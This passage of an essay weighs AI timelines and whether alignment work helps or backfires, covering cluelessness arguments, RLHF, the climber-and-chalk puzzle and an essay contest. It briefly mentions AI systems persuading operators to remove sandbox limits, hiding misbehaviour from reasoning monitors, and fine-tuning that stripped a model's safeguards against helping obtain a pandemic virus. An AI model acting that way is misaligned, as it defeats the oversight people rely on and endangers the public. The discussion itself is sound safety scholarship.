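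Different dangers also call for different timing. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so governments have to test models before release and should plan for such models to arrive on the earlier plausible dates. Governments can adjust help for workers as jobs disappear, but a system of benefits and retraining takes years to set up. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a year or two, a government that waited for the unemployment figures before building that system would be too late.

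The report suggests signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that would take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. The first sign may be close. If METR's longest time horizon, which was 27 hours in November 2026, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. That projection applies only to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

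The report argues against having such signs trigger action automatically, because experts disagree about what each milestone means and the right response depends on circumstances. It also notes that AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. That is a good reason to prefer firmer commitments, because officials who are free to decide afterwards that a milestone didn't matter will probably do so when acting would be expensive.

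### Which alignment work is robust?

Alignment work is robust if it would help in most of the futures people take seriously, whether advanced AI comes early or late and whether alignment proves easy or hard. It should also remain useful if developers change how they build AI. Large language models did not exist in 2017, and something equally new may exist in another nine years.

Tests of whether a system behaves well when it has no sign that it is being monitored are useful in a fairly wide range of futures. Engineers will need them for any kind of AI, and governments can use the results to decide whether to slow down. Individual tests go out of date quickly, so supporting people who know how to design new ones has more lasting value. Limits on which files and networks an agent can reach are also useful in many futures, because they don't require anyone to know the agent's goals. These limits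 may fail if a system can persuade its operators to remove them.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning takes few resources and works today, but it depends on companies continuing to build models that reason in readable language. An agreement to keep this reasoning readable would therefore make existing monitoring methods much more robust. Ord thinks that research which improved performance by making the reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. Mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would behave don't depend on today's models, but they may take decades to produce anything that engineers can use.

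Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, adds that researchers should worry more about trusting a bad method than about rejecting a good one, because the first mistake may lose everything while the second loses some time. He therefore prefers methods that rely on few assumptions. For example, a system designed to discover objective moral truths could go badly wrong if there are none, while a system that leaves the question open might work either way. This is sensible advice for a laboratory that can wait, but it is harder to follow in a race, because a competitor may release a system that uses the rejected method, or no method at all.

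An individual project doesn't have to be useful in every scenario. Ord recommends that people specialise, with some preparing for advanced AI to arrive within two years and others building institutions that will matter only after ten. Theoretical work that needs 15 years can be worthwhile even though it would be useless if superintelligence arrived in 2029, as long as someone else is preparing for that date. Ord thinks governments still do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for a late one.

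## Whether anyone can know that alignment work helps

Advice about when to do alignment work assumes that the work makes the future better. But a project that prevents one disaster may help to cause another, or change the distant future in ways nobody has imagined. Philosophers call the resulting condition *cluelessness*, in which people have no adequate reason to judge the total consequences of one action better than, worse than or equal to those of another. If people are clueless about alignment work, the unpredictability of AI undermines the case for that work as well as forecasts about AI.

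The philosopher James Lenman set out the problem in 2000. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, with no way of knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Anyone whose actions affect which people are born is in much the same position, because those people have descendants of their own. Lenman concluded that we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of our actions, so total consequences are a poor guide to what we should do.

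Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. A man who helps an old woman across the road holds up a few drivers, which may slightly change when they conceive children, and so which children they have. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping her, and he has no reason to think either more likely. He can therefore ignore the possibility and help her.

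Greaves was more troubled by cases where specific reasons point in opposite directions and nobody knows how to weigh them, which she called *complex cluelessness*. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, but they may also change population size, with good and bad effects on wages, politics and the environment for generations. Alignment work resembles the case of the nets more than that of the old woman. It may stop an AI system from misbehaving, but it may also help a company sell that system and build a stronger one sooner. We can't assume these effects cancel out just because they are hard to compare.

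### Beliefs without a single number

Suppose someone offers you a bet on a tennis match between two players you have never heard of. You might feel unable to give the first player an exact chance of winning, such as 50% or 60%. You could represent this with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability distributions instead of one. Your set might include every chance from 20% to 80%.

If the bet pays £100 when the first player wins, its expected value is anywhere between £20 and £80. At a price of £10, buying is better than refusing because the bet is worth more than £10 under every distribution. At £90, refusing is better because the bet is worth less than £90 under every distribution. At £50, buying is better under some distributions and refusing is better under others, so neither choice is better overall. This rule is called *maximality*. One option beats another only if it has the higher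 expected value under every admissible distribution, meaning every distribution that your evidence allows.

The two choices at £50 are not equally good in the ordinary sense. If they were, a £1 discount would decide between them, but at £49 the distributions still rank them differently. Small improvements often make no difference under this rule, which matters for charity because most donors can make only small improvements. Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" argues that the rule is plausible under deep uncertainty and conflicts with many of effective altruists' proposed rankings of causes. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that both suits a concern for the long term and fully accounts for the depth of our uncertainty.

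### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness makes the problem worse. Greaves's donor can at least list the effects that worry her. DiGiovanni thinks that many of the most important consequences have never occurred to anyone, or have occurred to people only in vague outline. In DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, the argument has this form:

1. To prefer one action for its total consequences, we need grounds to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems sensible.
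2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such grounds for either action, or for calling them equal.
3. Our understanding of any action's consequences across the whole universe and all of time is that coarse.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring any action for its total consequences.

One source of coarseness is what DiGiovanni calls the catch-all, meaning every possible future that our existing ideas don't cover. We can't assume that these futures resemble the ones we have thought of, because, as DiGiovanni points out, our ideas are unlikely to be a fair sample. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, and members of a small community tend to pick up the same ideas from each other. A new idea can also reverse a judgement. For example, campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might seem kind until someone suggests that human sympathy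 could help misaligned systems take over.

Familiar categories are coarse too. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which people keep 1% of all reachable resources. We could divide the category further, but ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 kinds of future. We would still have to imagine particular cases within each kind to judge how good it was.

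### One project with two opposite totals

DiGiovanni applies this to a research project meant to stop AI systems from taking control. He sorts futures into four kinds. Three differ in who fixes the values that govern civilisation as it spreads into space: rogue AI systems, fairly benevolent humans, or fairly malevolent humans. The fourth, the catch-all, contains every other future. He sets the scale so that the value of a future under rogue AI lies between 0 and 1.

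In the table, the project cuts the chance of rogue AI by two percentage points. Half of that probability moves to a future shaped by benevolent humans, and most of the rest moves to the catch-all. Each future's contribution is its change in probability multiplied by its value, and the two cases differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value, hopeful case | Contribution | Value, gloomy case | Contribution |
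|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

The project does exactly what its designers hoped in both cases, but it makes the future better in one and worse in the other. Its effect is positive only if the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42. Under the maximality rule, someone who can't rule out either case has no reason, based on total consequences, to prefer the project to doing nothing.

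DiGiovanni argues that kind people might make a worse future than rogue machines, because we know little about how either would behave over millions of years. Humans might be unusually stubborn about moral questions, for instance. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* adds that if humanity survives and settles other planets, it may take factory farming with it.

DiGiovanni also varies the effects of the project. With another set of values, the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 if the project raises the chance of rogue AI by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by half a point. The project might do this by making companies complacent. With a third set, the total falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003 if most of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to the catch-all instead of to benevolent humans. The project might, for example, affect the race between countries and make a war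 more likely.

He says that he pulled all these numbers "out of thin air" and that their arbitrariness is the point, since he sees no good reason to choose narrower ranges. The example therefore illustrates how the sign of a project's value can flip, without showing that it does. Someone who was confident that a benevolent human future was worth at least 1.5 on this scale would get a positive total in both versions of the table. The result depends on how wide the ranges have to be, and the best evidence about that comes from past safety work.

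### Safety work that may have backfired

The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed it in the 2010s as a step towards alignment. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that earlier chatbots were often offensive, and that the method made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, the press and governments to accept. ChatGPT then helped to start an enormously expensive race towards superintelligence.

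Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay. He thought cruder methods could have fixed many of the same faults, so human feedback had made only a modest difference to AI's commercial progress. Without it, he argued, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. He also saw the method as a foundation for better ones. Nobody can check these claims by rerunning the past decade without human feedback. Several years after ChatGPT's release, well-informed people still disagree about whether the research did more good than harm. This disagreement supports DiGiovanni better than a clear failure would, because if people can't tell whether a project did more good than harm even in hindsight, they will also have trouble predicting it.

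In another case, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* suggests that this may have increased the risk of extinction by laying the groundwork for a business whose morals are unclear. This overstates the grant's effect, because OpenAI already existed and its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, although much of that money never arrived. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Its director took a seat on OpenAI's board, where he could press for safety. That was a reasonable hope, but the influence turned out to be weak. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within days.

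Even warning people may have done harm. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously. The same warnings brought researchers into alignment and persuaded some governments to start testing AI models. Companies had good commercial reasons to build powerful AI anyway, so the publicity may have affected which companies led more than whether they competed to build it.

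### Does alignment make dangerous knowledge easier to get?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written about AI, thinks the problem goes beyond a few unlucky projects. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology, perhaps an engineered virus, that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but an AI system good enough to make great discoveries in medicine might also find it. He is less concerned with who controls the system than with how much destructive power it gives its users.

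Alignment may stop a system from helping a terrorist, but Nielsen doubts that this protection can last. Armies will want versions without the restrictions, and other people can remove the restrictions themselves. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Alignment also makes AI products more attractive, which brings in more money to build stronger ones. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he desperately hopes to be wrong.

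He doesn't want anyone to build misaligned systems. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which she needs for the Olympics, though thinking about nothing else will slow her down. He would rather see people strengthen governments and society's defences outside the AI companies.

This is a good argument against treating alignment as the whole of safety. It is less convincing as an argument that alignment work does net harm, because the work would have to speed up AI enough to outweigh the reduced risk of losing control. Suppose a project lowers that risk by two percentage points. To do net harm, it would have to raise the risk of an equally bad disaster from misuse by more than two points. Research that makes a product much easier to sell could plausibly do that, but a test that gives a company a reason to delay a release is unlikely to. Nielsen's preferred work could also backfire,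 since stronger defences might persuade companies that they can safely go faster.

### The climber and the chalk

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne have a different reason to think that safety measures could make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls, and instead of breaking a few bones she may die. The kind thing to do is to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

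1. A serious failure is certain to happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, so we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up. An optimist might say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that safety depends on fallible people and requires precision, while destruction doesn't, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Even if safety kept pace on average, one bad moment with a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

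Another objection is that we learn from failures. The reply is that if refusing chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. This misses part of the objection. If the climber gets up after a small fall and starts again, refusing chalk has caused a broken ankle without preventing the later fall. The argument works only if an early AI disaster leads to lasting restraint.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that an early disaster would do 1 unit of damage and a later one 100, that the later one will happen unless something prevents it, and that safety measures rule out the early one. If the measures can't prevent the later disaster, they make things worse overall if an early disaster has more than a 1% chance of leading to lasting restraint. If they have a 50% chance of preventing it, they make things worse only if that chance of restraint is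 more than 51%.

The argument is surprisingly strong for someone who is certain that alignment will fail, but weak for anyone who gives it a fair chance. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect that near-perfect safety will be very hard to achieve, which are far from enough to make failure certain. Their argument does count against measures that only hide or postpone faults. It has little force against measures that make failures both rarer and less severe, as they admit handles fixed to the rock could do for falls in their climbing analogy. Limits on what an AI agent can reach may work in the same way.

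### How wide should the range be?

None of these cases proves that alignment work does harm, but together they make it hard to rule out. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill deny that reasonable uncertainty extends that far. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes from their 2021 defence of longtermism, they say that no reasonable set of probability distributions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save 0.001 lives or fewer per $100, which is one life per $100,000. This also excludes every distribution on which the work does more harm than good.

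For AI safety work in general, that claim seems too confident. Nielsen, who is well informed, thinks much of this work is harmful. A donor who chose carefully, avoiding research that mainly improves products, might have better grounds for the claim. But DiGiovanni's ranges may be too wide. If they have to allow for every story someone can tell, we will be clueless even about crossing the road, since the trip could in principle lead to anything.

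DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement when we understand well how our actions work and have a record of success in similar situations. We meet both conditions when we cross the road, but neither when we try to shape civilisation after superintelligence. Jim Buhler objects in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that nobody has said where understanding stops being good enough. Alignment research covers a wide range between those extremes. We understand fairly well how a test can reveal a fault in next year's model, but we barely understand how repairing it will affect other galaxies.

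Another reply is that the effects we haven't thought of should cancel out, because we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni objects that each new discovery should also change our view of what remains undiscovered, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance. One could answer that an estimate can be balanced now even if later evidence will change it, just as heads and tails have equal odds before a coin lands. But treating unimagined futures like the two sides of a coin relies on the principle of indifference, which gave contradictory answers about superintelligence.

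Some critics think our judgement about the far future must be at least slightly better than chance, and that even a slight advantage should decide the matter. DiGiovanni replies that our judgement might be biased instead. Slightly reliable judgement is still useful, but we can't rely on judgement that a hidden bias may have made worse than chance. Carlsmith says we have to bet one way or the other, but having to choose gives us no reason to think either option is better.

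In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know the relevant facts but not have worked out what they imply. West argues that we can then estimate how much we have probably missed and keep thinking until the danger is small enough. This should work for a chess player, who can see the whole board, but it is less promising when the missing consideration depends on a fact nobody has discovered yet.

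### Can a movement learn from its mistakes?

Richard Ngo agrees that some of what the AI safety movement has done has backfired, but he thinks much of it has also succeeded. He compares the movement to an adolescent gaining experience, and suggests that the lessons it learns now may matter more than its early mistakes. People have always had to make decisions in unfamiliar circumstances. Someone considering emigrating to America in the 1700s could not have known how it would turn out, but could still decide sensibly. Ngo similarly trusts instincts such as honesty because they have helped people work together, even when nobody could explain exactly how.

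DiGiovanni answers that those instincts developed in small groups, where people soon found out whether cooperation was working. No one will get such feedback on whether an AI safety movement improved the universe. The movement's founders presumably also thought it obvious that warning people about a danger would help avert it.

Ngo's argument is stronger where results arrive within a few years. Google's engineers learned from an accidental penalty on a model's reasoning that such penalties can hide misbehaviour, and other developers can use that lesson. Donors have learned that a board seat may give them little control over a company. Such lessons help people choose work more likely to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a future run by humans would be worth 2.0 or 0.2, so DiGiovanni's doubts on that question remain.

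### An essay competition on cluelessness

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive criticism. The site published a selection of the entries in August during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026).

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and the large prize stayed open. All three judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, had helped develop arguments for cluelessness, so their verdict alone is weak evidence that the argument is sound, and their reasons are more informative.

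The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize by considering cases with more than two options. Suppose we have no idea whether some statement is true, so our admissible probabilities for it run from 0.5% to 99.5%. We can choose a gamble that saves 100 people if the statement is true, a gamble that saves 100 if it is false, or an option that saves one person for certain. We can also toss a coin to choose between the gambles. The table gives the expected number of lives saved for each option.

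| Option | Statement has a 0.5% chance | 50% chance | 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the gambles | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither gamble beats the certain option of saving one person under every probability, so DiGiovanni's rule gives us no reason to prefer either gamble. Yet the certain option is never the best choice, and the coin toss beats it in every column. A choice like the coin toss is called a *mixed action*. Thornley uses the general result that, under standard assumptions, any option that is best under no admissible distribution is worse than some mixed action. If such options exist in real life, DiGiovanni's conclusion that no action is ever justifiably preferable to another would be false.

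Thornley thinks they are common, and that we should avoid them and choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one admissible distribution. We could find one by taking the probabilities we would name if forced, then calculating expected values as usual. For most people this would be very close to ordinary decision-making.

Clifton called the argument neat but doubted that being best under one distribution was a strong reason to choose an option. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be the best option under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving and campaigning for a pause. Thornley's rule could permit both, so an alignment researcher could not use it to choose between them. Clifton also doubted that people could reliably identify the options that are not best under any distribution. The essay shows that "nothing is better than anything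 else" is too strong, at least in theory, but it supports alignment work only as one permissible choice among several.

### Better by degrees

Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is all or nothing. If an action's expected value lies somewhere between a tiny loss and a gain of a million, maximality gives us no reason to prefer it to doing nothing. If a little new evidence then rules out the loss, the action becomes definitely better. Vinding thinks it more sensible to say that the action was already better to a high degree.

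One of his suggestions is to divide the midpoint of the range of expected values by half the range's width. The result is 1 if the lowest estimate is zero, −1 if the highest is zero, and 0 if the range is centered on zero. Ranges entirely above zero also count as 1, and ranges entirely below zero count as −1.

We can test Vinding's measure on DiGiovanni's AI project, whose total in the table runs from −0.0122 to +0.0058. The measure is about −0.36, a moderate case against the project. If we decide that a benevolent human future could not be worth less than 1.0, the worst total becomes −0.0042 and the measure rises to +0.16, a weak case in favour. The verdict changes only because we moved an endpoint that DiGiovanni made up.

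Clifton's main worry was of this kind. He thinks the boundaries of our uncertainty are so vague that we often couldn't say whether an action was better even to some degree. Mogensen was unsure what the degrees meant, because whether to prefer an option seems to be a yes-or-no question. These are serious difficulties for the formula, though Vinding offers it only as an example. Vinding's objection to the sudden jump still seems right, because a rule that treats a one-sided case exactly like a balanced one ignores information that most people would want to use.

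### Setting some consequences aside

A third approach, called *bracketing*, is to base a decision only on the consequences we are not clueless about. If we know that a bed net will protect a child but have no idea how it will affect the year 3000, we give the net. It is hard to say which consequences we may set aside, since someone could divide them up to suit any conclusion.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially that shared second prize with Vinding, proposes dividing them by person. We ask whether one option is clearly better for each person, ignore the people for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. The essay defends this method against a case that led earlier writers to reject it. In that case, three people will receive the benefits shown, depending on the result of an event whose probability nobody can estimate at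 all.

| Option and event | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is certainly better off with A. For the other two, the better option depends on the event, so the method sets them aside and chooses A. Yet B produces nine more units of benefit than A whatever happens. *Impartial Partially* accepts this because, before the event, only person 1 could complain about a particular choice. That is a respectable view about fairness, but someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would give up a lot by accepting it.

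Mogensen pointed out that the answer depends on how we identify people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would receive 20 under B, A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni liked the essay's method but doubted that bracketing would give much practical guidance. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we would still have to weigh these benefits and harms against each other. Alignment work would raise similar difficulties if we could identify distant people it would clearly help or harm.

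### What the argument leaves standing

DiGiovanni's argument applies to people who want to judge actions by all their consequences, for everyone, everywhere and at all times. If the argument is sound, it makes every other cause as hard to justify on these grounds as alignment research, including preventing malaria, reducing the risk of nuclear war, banning superintelligence and building it faster. Doing nothing would be just as hard to justify, since inaction also affects the whole future. Anyone who uses the argument to reject alignment work but then campaigns for a halt to AI development is applying it inconsistently.

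This argument doesn't favour caution or further study either. DiGiovanni imagines someone who could spend her time thinking and would later find a project that is better than doing nothing under every distribution. That project might still not be better than what she would have done otherwise, so she has no reason of this kind to start thinking. The usual case for keeping choices open would need other support.

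*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends that people who are unsure whether AI safety does good spread their effort across many causes. A reader replied that someone who is completely clueless about a cause has no reason to support it at all, and the author admitted being inconsistent on this point. Spreading effort makes sense for someone who can roughly estimate the odds that a cause does good, but not for someone with no grounds to prefer a cause to its opposite.

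The argument does threaten a common reason for prioritizing alignment work over other good causes, which is that it protects an enormous number of future lives. Someone who ranks alignment work above malaria prevention for that reason needs to know that the work makes the far future better on balance, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody can make that judgement.

People also have reasons that don't depend on the whole future. DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion, which can still guide someone who is clueless about total consequences, and concern for people now alive is another such reason. If a superintelligence killed everyone next decade, that would be terrible for them whatever happened in distant galaxies a million years later. Whether a benevolent human future is worth 2.0 or 0.2 makes no difference to someone who mainly wants to prevent those deaths.

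She would still have to ask whether a particular project makes a takeover less likely. DiGiovanni's invented range for this runs from two percentage points less likely to one point more likely. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, the project would save 160 million lives in expectation at one end of the range and lose 80 million at the other. Researchers can narrow this range, but not the uncertainty about the value of the far future, by running experiments on current models and by checking whether companies use a new method to make their systems safer or mainly to release them sooner.
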